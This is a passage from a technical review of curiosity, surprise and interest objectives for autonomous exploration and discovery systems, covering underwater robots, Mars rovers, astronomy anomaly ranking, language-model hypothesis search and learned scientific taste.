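Here *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and *P*(*h* | *x*) its probability afterwards. Somebody has to supply the hypotheses, their starting probabilities, and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis.

The software can calculate Bayesian surprise only after it has measured something. To choose a target beforehand, it needs the *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty that a measurement would bring:

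*G* = *H*(*h*) − Σₓ *p*(*x*) *H*(*h* | *x*)

*H* is Shannon entropy, −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, which is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain equals the average Bayesian surprise over all possible results, so calculating it requires the same three ingredients.

### Two coins

Suppose an explorer can look at either of two sites, and each look shows heads or tails. Site N is pure noise. Each look is a fair coin flip, and the software already models it as one. Site L's coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, each equally likely.

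Before the first look, the chance of heads is one half at both sites, so both are equally unpredictable. A result at N changes nothing in the model. At L, heads is nine times as likely from one version of the coin as from the other, so a single head raises the probability of the 90% version from 0.5 to 0.9. Either a head or a tail reduces the uncertainty about which version is at L from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

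| Quantity (bits) | Site N | Site L |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, first look | 1 | 1 |
| Average prediction error, second look | 1 | 0.68 |
| Average prediction error, after many looks | 1 | 0.47 |
| Learning progress from the first look | 0 | 0.32 |
| Expected information gain, first look | 0 | 0.53 |
| Expected information gain, second look | 0 | 0.21 |

Prediction error is the same at both sites at first, but after one look at L it is higher at N. An explorer that maximised prediction error would then stay at N for the rest of the mission. An explorer that maximised expected information gain would go to L, where the reward shrinks as the answer becomes clear. The total expected gain at L can't exceed 1 bit, because the initial uncertainty was only 1 bit.

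The expected gain at N is zero only because the software's model specifies that the coin is fair. If the model treated every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the first look at N would have an expected gain of 0.28 bits. The explorer would look at L first, then at N, and would need several looks at N to establish that more would yield little information.

### The noisy TV

Site N is a minimal version of the noisy TV problem. In experiments published in 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave a curiosity-driven agent an action that changed the channel. Every change produced a picture the agent's model couldn't predict, and the agent learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces the concern to Schmidhuber's 1991 work and describes robust exploration despite such noise as an open problem.

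A maze experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) shows how noise can also distort the measurement of exploration. In one of the maze's four rooms, the observation included a random number that changed at every step. An agent with a common curiosity bonus, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The curious agent also visited 91% of the 371 possible states, against 36% for the other agent, but this gap overstates how much better it explored because many of those states are the same place with a different random number. The noise lowered the curious agent's success rate by about 11% and the other's by about 8%, so in this small maze it wasted a lot of the curious agent's time but did little extra harm to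 the result.

One remedy is to reward learning progress, as the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does. It rewards an agent for improving its predictions, on the reasoning that the agent cannot get better at predicting an unlearnable event. Another remedy is to reward information gain, which *CIG* (2026) tests in a harder setting where the agent can trigger the noise itself. One action fills part of the image with new random content, so the agent controls when the noise changes but not what appears.

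In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) use two conditions, novelty and learnability, to explain the problem. A sequence is novel to an observer if later items keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knew at a fixed time. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence makes later items easier to predict. Steady static is learnable because an observer can work out its overall distribution, but then it stops being novel. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

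Explorers encounter less contrived noise, such as the moving shadows and compression artefacts that distorted some novelty scores. This noise would also keep prediction error high, no matter how many pictures the software had seen.

### A curious robot under water

Girdhar and Dudek (2015), in *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring*, wanted an underwater robot to pass quickly over familiar ground and linger over anything unusual, because a robot that surveys the seabed evenly records mostly sand. In earlier work they used a surprise score only to control the robot's speed along a fixed path. In this paper, the score also influenced where the robot went.

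The software divides each picture into cells and describes each cell with "words", which are codes for small visual features and textures. It then groups words that tend to occur together into topics. A topic often corresponds to a kind of terrain, such as sand or coral, although nobody names the topics or labels any pictures. The software revises the topics as new pictures arrive.

To score a neighbouring cell, it assigns a topic *z* to each of the cell's *W* words and checks how common those topics have been along the robot's path:

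topic perplexity = exp( −(1/*W*) Σ log *P*(*z* | path) )

If 90% of the path so far has been sand and 10% coral, a cell of pure sand scores 1.1 and a cell of pure coral scores 10. Once coral makes up half the path, its score falls to 2. The software divides each score by a term that is larger near places the robot has already visited, then chooses the next step at random, with probability proportional to the result.

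Girdhar and Dudek first tested this rule in simulation, moving a virtual robot from cell to cell over two aerial pictures and one picture of a coral reef. For each path length, they started the robot at 20 random points and used the topics it learned along the way to label the whole picture. They measured the mutual information between these labels and a person's, which is how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. They compared the rule with a random walk, a rule that only avoided visited places, and a version of the curiosity rule that scored the words directly.

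After 80 steps, topic perplexity scored 1.51 and 1.20 times as high as the next best rule on the aerial pictures, but only 1.05 times as high on the reef. The rules did not differ statistically at 40 steps or fewer, and by 320 steps avoiding visited places did just as well on average. Curiosity therefore helped most when the robot had enough time to reach several kinds of terrain but too little to travel across the whole map, and it would add almost nothing to a long mission in a small area.

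The word-based version did surprisingly badly in most cases. Girdhar and Dudek suspect that it drew the robot to, and kept it in, terrain with a complicated mixture of features, where individual words stay hard to predict. This is the noisy TV problem in a natural setting. Grouping words into topics helps because once the software has a topic for tangled weed, it can treat a patch of it as one familiar thing.

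*Curiosity Based Exploration for Learning Terrain Models* (2013), an earlier paper on the method, justifies it by saying that observations with high perplexity have high information gain. This is not always true. In the coin example, every look at site N has a perplexity of 2 but an information gain of zero. Topic perplexity measures rarity, and it works as a curiosity objective as long as the model can learn from the rare terrain.

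The researchers also ran the software on Aqua, an amphibious robot, in three trials at sea. Near a coral head surrounded by sand, the robot kept returning to the coral. Over a sparsely populated seabed, it stayed with the plants and corals. In the remaining trial, they wanted to test its behavior around a fish, but they couldn't get one to cooperate, so they used a scuba diver. The robot followed the diver and hovered above him whenever he stopped.

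These trials had no baseline or numerical score, so they show only that the software ran in real time and produced plausible behaviour. The diver was the rarest thing in view, but a biologist surveying the reef would have had no use for the footage. Animals may also react to a robot that follows them. *Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles* (2026) used CUREE, a later six-thruster robot from Girdhar's group, alongside a robot shaped like a sea turtle.

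### Maps of competing explanations

Unlike Aqua, which built its own categories, a rover can start from explanations written by geologists. In *Planetary Robotic Exploration Driven by Science Hypotheses for Geologic Mapping*, Candela, Thompson and colleagues (2017) introduced the science hypothesis map, which gives each explanation a probability at each place. This kind of map later guided the Zoë rover. In a test based on Cuprite, a mining district in Nevada, routes planned for information gain did better than routes planned without regard to the science. In *Planetary Rover Exploration Combining Remote and In Situ Measurements*, Candela, Kodgule and colleagues (2020) combined satellite and rover data in a similar way and confirmed their simulations with a real rover in Nevada. Earlier field experiments near Amboy Crater in California, described in *Autonomous Science during Large-Scale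 Robotic Survey*, also used information theory to plan where a rover should take spectra.

The map needs a chain of probabilities linking explanations to instrument readings. Thompson, Candela and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Spectroscopic Models for Remote Exploration*, built one by turning a science traceability matrix into a probability model. They found that geologists could say whether a mineral was consistent with a particular origin far more easily than they could give a probability. The team therefore asked for yes-or-no answers and converted them to probabilities with a single parameter, α, which sets how likely an inconsistent mineral is to appear anyway. They estimated α from how often incompatible minerals appeared side by side in airborne data, and chose 0.035 for broad geological origins.

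This means scientists don't have to supply some of the numbers that Smith and colleagues had so much trouble with in the Atacama. But they still have to list every origin worth considering and every mineral that could indicate it.

Zoë's field trial ran in 2021 and 2022 at two sites in Arizona and one in Utah. In *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) gave the rover six possible origins for each unit of rock, including deposition by rivers, lakes or seas, alteration by hot water, and igneous activity. A program called Tetracorder identified minerals from the rover's spectra, and a look-up table linked each mineral to its possible origins. The rover then drove to the most uncertain place within 50 metres and repeated the process.

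The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which people analysed the data and chose each stop. The figures below come from the Utah site, where they also tried a search radius of 100 metres.

| | People choose stops | Rover, 50 m radius | Rover, 100 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (hours) | 20.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Mast spectra per hour | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
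| Distance (km per hour) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The 100-metre run looks fastest partly because it left out several close-up measurements. The rest of the time saved comes largely from not waiting for people, and a rover driving a fixed route without waiting would have saved much of it too. Wang and colleagues say that a claim of autonomous scientific decision-making needs an explicit objective, choices that change with the evidence, and a meaningful baseline. Zoë met the first two conditions, but the trial had no baseline rover that chose its stops at random or at regular intervals, so it can't show how much the uncertainty map contributed.

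Noe Dobrea and colleagues measure scientific yield by the rate of data collection. They report that the extra data didn't change the conclusions, because the probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements. They argue that more data still raise the chance of an unexpected find, which is reasonable, but the trial didn't test it.

The results were better on accuracy. On the team's starting map of Utah, made from airborne data, the likeliest explanations were hot water and low-grade metamorphism. After the rover's measurements, deposition by rivers, lakes or seas became the single leading explanation for seven of the eight units it assessed. A geologist who had independently surveyed the site reached the same main conclusion.

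Zoë's rule also differs from expected information gain, as the coins show. It sent the rover where the most origins were still possible, whether or not the rover's instruments could tell them apart. If two origins leave exactly the same minerals, a place can, like site N, stay uncertain no matter how many spectra the rover takes. Calculating the expected gain would show that another spectrum there was useless.

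### Answers to someone else's question

During Zoë's first season, the look-up table linked the clay mineral kaolinite to alteration by hot water but omitted weathering in soil, which can also produce it. Kaolinite was common at the sites, so the rover's conclusions were consistently wrong. The researchers think the science team would have found the mistake with another round of checking.

Illustrative numbers show why the rover couldn't have noticed the error. Suppose hot water and soil weathering are equally likely at the start. With a correct table, kaolinite is equally likely under both explanations, so finding it provides no information about which is right. If the table instead makes kaolinite 28 times as likely under hot water, one detection cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.22, an apparent gain of 0.78 bits. An explorer maximising information gain would therefore look for more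 kaolinite.

Zoë could call for help when it found a mineral that fitted none of its hypotheses. That safeguard did not cover kaolinite because the table included it, although its entry was incomplete.

A model can also introduce errors when it extends its conclusions across a map. Thompson and colleagues simulated a traverse at Cuprite that clipped the edge of a large rock unit. Their model then raised its estimate of igneous rock across the whole unit, which contains almost none. Information gain measures how much a model's uncertainty falls, and that uncertainty can fall even when the model's conclusion is false.

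Even with a correct model, how much an explorer learns from an observation depends on the question it is trying to answer. Thompson and colleagues used airborne data to simulate ten traverses, each 200 metres long with 50 spectra, and calculated how much each one reduced uncertainty about the broad origin of the rocks and about which type of hot-water alteration had affected them. One traverse crossed Stonewall Playa, a featureless dry lakebed. In the model that used satellite data, its information gain about origin, per map location, was more than twice that of any other traverse, but it gave no useful information about alteration.

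The answer also depended on how the model treated space. When rock units drawn in advance replaced the satellite data, the playa went from the most informative traverse to the least informative for the same first question. A mission team would have to choose both the question and the map before the instruction "go where you will learn the most" had a definite meaning.

Information gain also doesn't measure importance. Suppose scientists think there is a 1% chance that a site holds signs of life. Their uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect test has an expected gain of 0.08 bits. Finding life would produce a Bayesian surprise of 6.6 bits, but the average is low because there is a 99% chance of finding nothing. A single look at coin L has more than six times the expected gain of the test, so an explorer that only maximized expected information gain would choose the coin.

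Scientists could correct this by giving each question a weight, but the objective would again depend on numbers they must choose beforehand. In their own framework, Hughes and colleagues explicitly leave what counts as interesting to the observer, who chooses the loss function, the rule that determines which prediction errors matter.

### Surprise as a guide to research

Since 2025, researchers have applied Bayesian surprise to the much wider choice of which hypothesis to test next. AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) receives a dataset but no research question. Language models propose hypotheses, write code to test them and interpret the results. The system rewards a hypothesis when its test results change a language model's answers about whether the hypothesis is true.

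The software estimates the model's starting belief by prompting it up to 30 times to judge whether a hypothesis is true. It then gives the model the test results and repeats the question. If *k* of *n* answers are "true" before the test and *m* of *n* afterwards, the expected belief moves from (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*) to (1 + *k* + *m*)/(2 + 2*n*). A result counts as a surprise only if this value crosses one half. For example, if 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the test and 3 of 30 afterwards, the belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which is a surprise. If 9 of 30 are "true" afterwards, the belief falls only to 0.55 and the result doesn't count.

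A tree search then builds new hypotheses on earlier ones, favouring branches that have produced surprises while still trying neglected ones. Limited to 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. That result concerns only what surprised the language model, so the researchers also asked people.

Researchers pooled 1,620 hypotheses from searches with four different rewards, and three people rated each one. About 67% of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise, which measures a change in the language model's answers, also surprised the raters. The other three rewards came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and the hypotheses they found surprised the raters 11%, 15% and 21% of the time, respectively. Bayesian surprise therefore predicted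 human surprise far better than the model's stated opinions did. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but the researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey service, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad scientific or technical field.

Another fault of AutoDiscovery was that it compared each result only with the language model's original beliefs and ignored what the search had already found. A second look at coin L would have earned the same reward as the first. DEMUD avoids this by updating its record after every choice. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, asked experts in neuroscience and social science to consider 50 hypotheses in each field alongside the five most similar earlier findings. The experts judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of the 44 neuroscience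 hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had marked as surprising, and to 8 of the 32 in social science.

The proposed remedy is to show the language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its starting belief. Across five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses from about 85 to 53. The extra context removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

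Using the corrected surprise as the reward made almost no difference to how many real surprises the search found. The search improved only when the researchers changed how it picked candidates, making it skip hypotheses on which earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief and prefer those least similar to anything tested before. These changes raised the number of surprises that survived the correction by about 31%.

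It is much less clear whether surprising hypotheses are also the ones scientists want. The raters in the 2025 study scored how interesting each hypothesis was from 0 to 1, and the averages were almost the same for all four rewards, between 0.73 and 0.76. Bayesian surprise tied for last. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too subjective to make a useful reward. But the raters typically judged 20 hypotheses in about 20 minutes, often in fields they didn't know well, and they may have found nearly everything fairly interesting. We can't tell from ratings this uniform whether specialists would prefer the surprising hypotheses.

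## Learning what is interesting from people's choices and from language models

Agarwal and colleagues asked people to rate how interesting hypotheses were and concluded that interest was too subjective to be a useful reward. But people also reveal their interests through choices, such as opening one picture and skipping the next. Software can estimate an objective from these choices, so scientists don't have to supply weights or thresholds. Somebody still has to choose the features and decide whose choices to use.

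### Inferring a value from choices

The usual model gives every item a hidden value and assumes that people are more likely to select items with higher values. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, applies this model to mathematics and writes the chance that someone selects item *x* as:

*P*(select *x*) = *F*(*I*(*x*)), where *I*(*x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x*ₖ is a feature of the item, each *w*ₖ is the weight the person gives that feature, and *F* is any increasing function. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*b*−*I*)), where *b* sets how often the person selects anything. Its probability never reaches 0 or 1, so the model allows for people sometimes passing over things they value.

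Suppose a geologist cares about either pale rocks or layered ones, and a rover's software starts out 80% confident that it is pale ones. A rock with the property the geologist cares about has a value of 2, and any other rock has a value of 0. With *b* at −1, the geologist selects a rock with that property 73% of the time and one without it 27% of the time. The software then shows the geologist three rocks, none of which is both pale and layered.

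| Geologist's latest answer | Probability that layers matter | Expected value of a pale rock | Expected value of a layered rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Passes over a pale rock | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Selects a layered rock | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Passes over another pale rock | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Each answer multiplies the odds that layers matter by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the ranking reverses after the second answer. The rocks the geologist did not choose count as much as the one the geologist chose, unlike in the method desJardins and colleagues used to learn preferences over sets.

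Three answers are enough here because the software is choosing between only two explanations and already has a feature for layers.

### Which pictures to ask about

An underwater robot has to send its pictures by sound, so it can ask a scientist about only a few of them. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) present software that chooses which ones to send. They assume the scientist can't write down a rule for what is interesting, because otherwise the robot would already be using it.

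The software describes each picture by its mixture of topics, as Girdhar's earlier curious robot did, and predicts which topics the robot would find in places it hasn't visited. The operator answers only "interesting" or "not interesting". After each answer, the software refits a logistic model that converts a mixture of topics into a probability of interest. It then adds up these probabilities along many possible paths, and the robot follows the path with the highest total and sends another picture. Describing pictures by a few topics keeps the number of questions low, whereas learning from ordinary images can take hundreds of answers, too many for a deep-sea link to carry during a mission.

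The simplest ways to choose a picture are to pick one at random or to send every *n*th one. The software could also send the picture whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the operator's interests. Jamieson and colleagues proposed sending the one whose answer is most likely to improve the robot's route:

regret = average of [*R*(best path given the answer) − *R*(current path given the answer)]

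*R* is the predicted number of interesting pictures along a path, and the average runs over the two possible answers.

Suppose the robot can follow either of two paths, with ten pictures on each (the numbers are illustrative). One path crosses coral, which has a 0.6 probability of interesting the operator, so its predicted reward is 6. The other crosses sponges, which have a probability of 0.4, so its predicted reward is 4. If the operator called a sponge interesting, the model might raise that probability to 0.9, and the sponge path would then be worth 9, which is 3 more than the coral path. If the operator called it uninteresting, the robot would still take the coral path, so the expected regret for asking about the sponge is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot is most uncertain about a picture of weed, which has a probability of 0.5, but no weed grows along either path, so asking about it has an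 expected regret of 0.

The team ran 69,120 simulations on 30 artificial maps and on a map that experts had drawn from a picture of a coral reef. The regret rule collected at least as many interesting pictures as the other rules at every bandwidth, and up to 17% more than the next best. Its advantage shrank when the link was fast enough for the operator to label nearly everything, or so slow that the robot learned little before the mission ended. Choosing pictures by information gain gave a more accurate model of the operator's interests, but part of that accuracy was about terrain the robot would never visit.

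Learning during the mission mattered more than the choice of question. Robots that adapted their routes collected more reward than robots on fixed sweeps, up to 29.7% more at very low bandwidth and up to 230% more at high bandwidth.

The researchers generated all the answers to these questions by simulating an operator with a fixed level of interest in each topic. The simulated preferences therefore depended only on differences the robot could already recognise, and they never faded with repetition. The reward also values the fiftieth patch of coral as much as the first. A real biologist would be harder to learn from, and the 17% gain may not hold at sea.

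### Separating oddities from artefacts

Astronomers already have their pictures on Earth, but far too many to look at. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia, will find over a billion radio galaxies, according to *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026). A novelty score can sort such a collection, but it also ranks image faults highly.

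Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, let an astronomer correct the ranking by rating some of the strangest objects from 0 to 5. The software predicts a rating *U* for every other object and adjusts its anomaly score *S*:

*Ŝ* = *S* tanh(*δ* − 1 + arctanh(0.1 + 0.85*U*/5)), where *δ* = exp(*d*/*d*₀)

Here *d* is the distance in feature space to the nearest object the astronomer has rated, and *d*₀ is the average of those distances. The predicted rating strongly affects an object's score when the object is near a rated one. When the object is far from any rated one, *δ* is large, the tanh term is close to 1, and the object keeps its original score.

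| Object (illustrative) | Anomaly score | Predicted rating | Distance (*d*/*d*₀) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image fault | 0.90 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Merging galaxies | 0.70 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |

The image fault falls from first place to last. The unfamiliar object has a low predicted rating but keeps its score because the astronomer hasn't rated anything like it. It therefore still has a good chance of being seen by a person.

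Lochner and Bassett tested this on 61,578 galaxy pictures from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers had said whether each galaxy looked odd. They converted the volunteers' answers into ratings for the 200 most anomalous galaxies. Adjusting the list with these ratings roughly doubled the number of interesting galaxies in its first 100 places. They counted a galaxy as interesting only if at least 90% of volunteers had called it odd, so a galaxy that only an expert would recognise as odd counted as a mistake. The software's features described shape but not colour, so no number of ratings would have helped it find "green peas", a rare type of galaxy with an unusual colour.

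Astronomaly also led to a discovery in data from South Africa's MeerKAT telescope. *A unique, ring-like radio source with quadrilateral structure detected with machine learning* (2022) describes the object, a lopsided radio ring that the team named SAURON. Lochner writes that its physics is still undetermined and that it could be the remnant of a merger between supermassive black holes.

Because tanh never exceeds 1, Astronomaly's formula can only lower an anomaly score. An interesting object with a low anomaly score therefore stays low on the list, however highly the astronomer rates similar objects. This became a serious problem when astronomers switched to features learned by neural networks. Those features grouped similar galaxies much better, but they often put the interesting groups in the middle of feature space, where anomaly scores are low.

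*Astronomaly Protege* (2024) therefore drops the anomaly score. Lochner and Rudnick define an interesting source as "whatever an individual researcher or community decides it is". Their software, Protege, predicts a person's ratings directly and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It shows ten sources at a time, favouring those that might score highly, including some in parts of feature space where its predictions are uncertain.

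To test Protege, Lochner rated 1,031 radio sources from 1 to 5 and gave 86 a 4 or 5. Someone who looked at only 100 sources would find 8 of those 86 by choosing at random, 20 by starting with the most complex shapes, 32 by using the older Astronomaly and 48 by using Protege. Protege also gave high scores to a few sources that Lochner and Rudnick had rated low. When the two looked again, they decided that some of these deserved more study, including a faint halo with a long filament.

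Most of the interesting sources that Protege missed had faint structure that disappeared when the software scaled the brightness of the images. Protege also never ranked a nearly perfect ring of star formation, because the step that finds sources filters for complex objects and the ring's shape was too simple to pass. A rock that Rockster fails to outline is left out of the ranking in the same way.

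In *A targeted machine learning approach for detecting diffuse radio emission with Astronomaly*, Etsebeth, Lochner and colleagues (October 2026) trained Protege to look for one kind of source, faint clouds of radio emission in galaxy clusters. Of the 100 sources Protege ranked highest, 98 showed diffuse or extended emission, and 53 matched emission that experts had already catalogued in clusters. The team deliberately used the same catalogue to guide the training and to measure the result, in order to imitate a search within a single dataset. The test therefore measures how well Protege retrieves known objects rather than how well it finds new ones.

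Other astronomers have applied similar methods to much larger collections. *AnomalyMatch* (2025) describes software that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones while a user corrects it. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) reports the software's results on Hubble Space Telescope images. It found 417 previously unknown galaxy mergers and 138 possible gravitational lenses, as well as rarer objects, including two collisional ring galaxies and 18 jellyfish galaxies.

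Protege needed 100 ratings in its test and 400 for the full set of 6,161 sources. A Mars team could collect that many ratings from archived pictures and upload the trained model, but a robot at an unexplored seabed site would have no such archive. A bad ranking is also harder to correct for a rover, which usually can't go back to a rock, than for an astronomer, who can return to a galaxy next year.

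### Asking a language model

With language models, researchers can avoid collecting ratings, because the models have been trained on a lot of writing about what interests people. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used one to help an AI agent decide which skill to practise next. Learning progress, described earlier as a remedy for the noisy TV problem, steers an agent away from tasks it can't learn. But the agent can still end up practising endless small variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

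OMNI gives GPT-3 or GPT-4 a description of the agent's world and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and uses the model to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the practice time for tasks predicted to be boring by 0.001 and divides the agent's time among the rest according to learning progress.

The first test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks from the game as the interesting ones, then added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats of the first 15, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. In the third, set in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

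| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Random practice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. The language models could therefore reproduce the researchers' distinction, but the wording of the tasks made it easy to see. Two further tests in Crafter used combined tasks and synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which are also easy for a language model to recognise. The kitchen result is partly due to the other two methods practising randomly generated tasks that were often too hard to learn. People did not rate the tasks in any of these tests.

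Zhang and colleagues expected a language model's judgement of what is interesting to become less reliable if another system optimised against it. An agent that tries to invent tasks the model labels interesting might find some that people don't consider interesting. Zhang's team proposed correcting the model with regular human feedback but didn't test this.

Later systems gave language models more to decide. Gangloff lists OMNI-EPIC (2025), a successor in which the model also chooses the next problem and the training environments are written as code, and The AI Scientist (2024), in which language models review research ideas the system has generated. Studies comparing such judgements with people's gave mixed results. Gu and Krenn found in 2024 that GPT-4o predicted experts' interest in research ideas about as well as a model trained on the experts' own ratings, though the trained model was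 more precise at the top of its ranking. According to Gangloff, Mishra and colleagues found in 2025 that language models did not reliably match people's views of which mathematical problems are interesting.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff compared computable features and language models with choices that mathematicians had already made. The main data came from Mathlib, a library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Others appear on curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, or have names. Gangloff treated marking, listing and naming as separate sets of choices and fitted the logistic model to each.

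The features include the lengths of the statement and the proof, the number of steps in the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the variety of subfields its proof draws on. For comparison, a language model that wasn't shown the theorems' names rated from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider each one. The table gives the chance that, of two theorems from the same subfield, each method ranks the one mathematicians singled out above the one they didn't.

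| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All available features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

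Each individual measure did worse than the combined profile, including the ratio of proof length to statement length, which some automated mathematics systems use alone. Adding later use to the profile made no difference, so most of what the features can detect is already available when someone finishes the proof.

When the language model was also given the proof, it improved, matching the features on main results and named results and beating them by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of which results mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks, which can't be seen from a theorem's structure. Adding the features still improved the language model's ranking on all three sets of choices, so a system would do best to use both. The two language models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

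Gangloff also tested how much the three groups' preferences had in common by ranking theorems with one shared set of weights. For main results, this lowered the score from 0.783 to 0.758. Random ranking scores 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% (0.258/0.283) of the improvement over random ranking. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results. The shared weights rank theorems higher when their proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of results from several subfields. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't help, but individual authors had small, stable preferences. The percentages cover only the part of people's choices that the features can predict. Mathematicians might disagree much more about elegance, for which the study has no feature.

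Choosing between close variants of a theorem was much harder. When Gangloff excluded clues from the surrounding text, in 33% of groups the features identified the version that mathematicians had kept, against 21% for random choice. That small gain disappeared or reversed on kinds of variant that the weights had not been fitted to. Definitions were also difficult, with a score of 0.609 from their form and 0.677 from how much later work used them. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which nobody can tell from the definition when it is new.

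Selections can also reflect fame and habit. Mathematicians cite and name the work of well-known authors more often than equally interesting work by others, and a theorem may be on a curriculum because it is easy to teach. Gangloff argues that such distortions affect the three sets of choices differently, so a preference common to all of them is unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is a reasonable response to distortion from the fame of individual authors, but a weaker one to habits that all mathematicians learn in training. Gangloff acknowledges this limit by describing the result as agreement within a culture.

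This method is harder to apply in fieldwork because Gangloff's features describe a finished proof, whereas a rover has to choose a rock before measuring it. In ordinary research papers, where the software had much less information about how results depend on each other, features of the statement alone scored only 0.529, barely better than chance. A geologist may learn more than that from a photograph of a rock, but the success rate on fully documented theorems can't be used to estimate how much more. A rover's record also contains only what someone chose to measure, so the missing targets include those scientists found dull and those they never noticed.

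### Training models in scientific taste

Several groups have trained models specifically to judge research instead of relying on general language models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as a record of what a scientific community values. The researchers first trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which papers would have more impact. They then used its predictions as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Judge also worked on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on. It kept its advantage when the researchers compared papers with similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so it probably hadn't just learned to recognise famous laboratories.

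Scientific Thinker learns to produce whatever ideas Scientific Judge rates highly, which is the kind of optimisation that worried Zhang and colleagues. Scientific Thinker's ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of strong language models, but it will take time to find out whether they would earn citations.

Citations also average the preferences of a whole community. *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focus instead on the taste of individual researchers. Gangloff's results suggest that personal preferences exist but add only a little to the shared ones, at least in mathematics.

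Without special training, language models still choose different research than scientists do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas with what human communities cited and pursued. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature and 18% at matching the ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

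A low match could mean that the models had found good ideas everyone else had overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This is fairly strong evidence that the unusual proposals were weaker. However, the reviewers came from the same research community whose taste the test measured, and nobody had yet carried out the proposals.

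## How far scientists agree with one another

Labellers and reviewers disagree among themselves, so a score for how well software matches their choices depends on the people as well as the software. In 2003, Castaño and colleagues at JPL expected science teams to be extremely reluctant to let a rover rank its own data without extensive testing on the ground. They built a web page where planetary geologists around the world could rank a set of pictures by priority and note their reasons. Standard statistics for rankings would show how consistent the experts were and how closely the software matched them.

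In February 2005, JPL researchers published a method for comparing rankings of images and used it to measure how closely human experts agreed. They suggested that this agreement could be an upper limit on how well an algorithm's ranking would match people's. A program that often disagrees with a geologist may be doing about as well as another geologist would.

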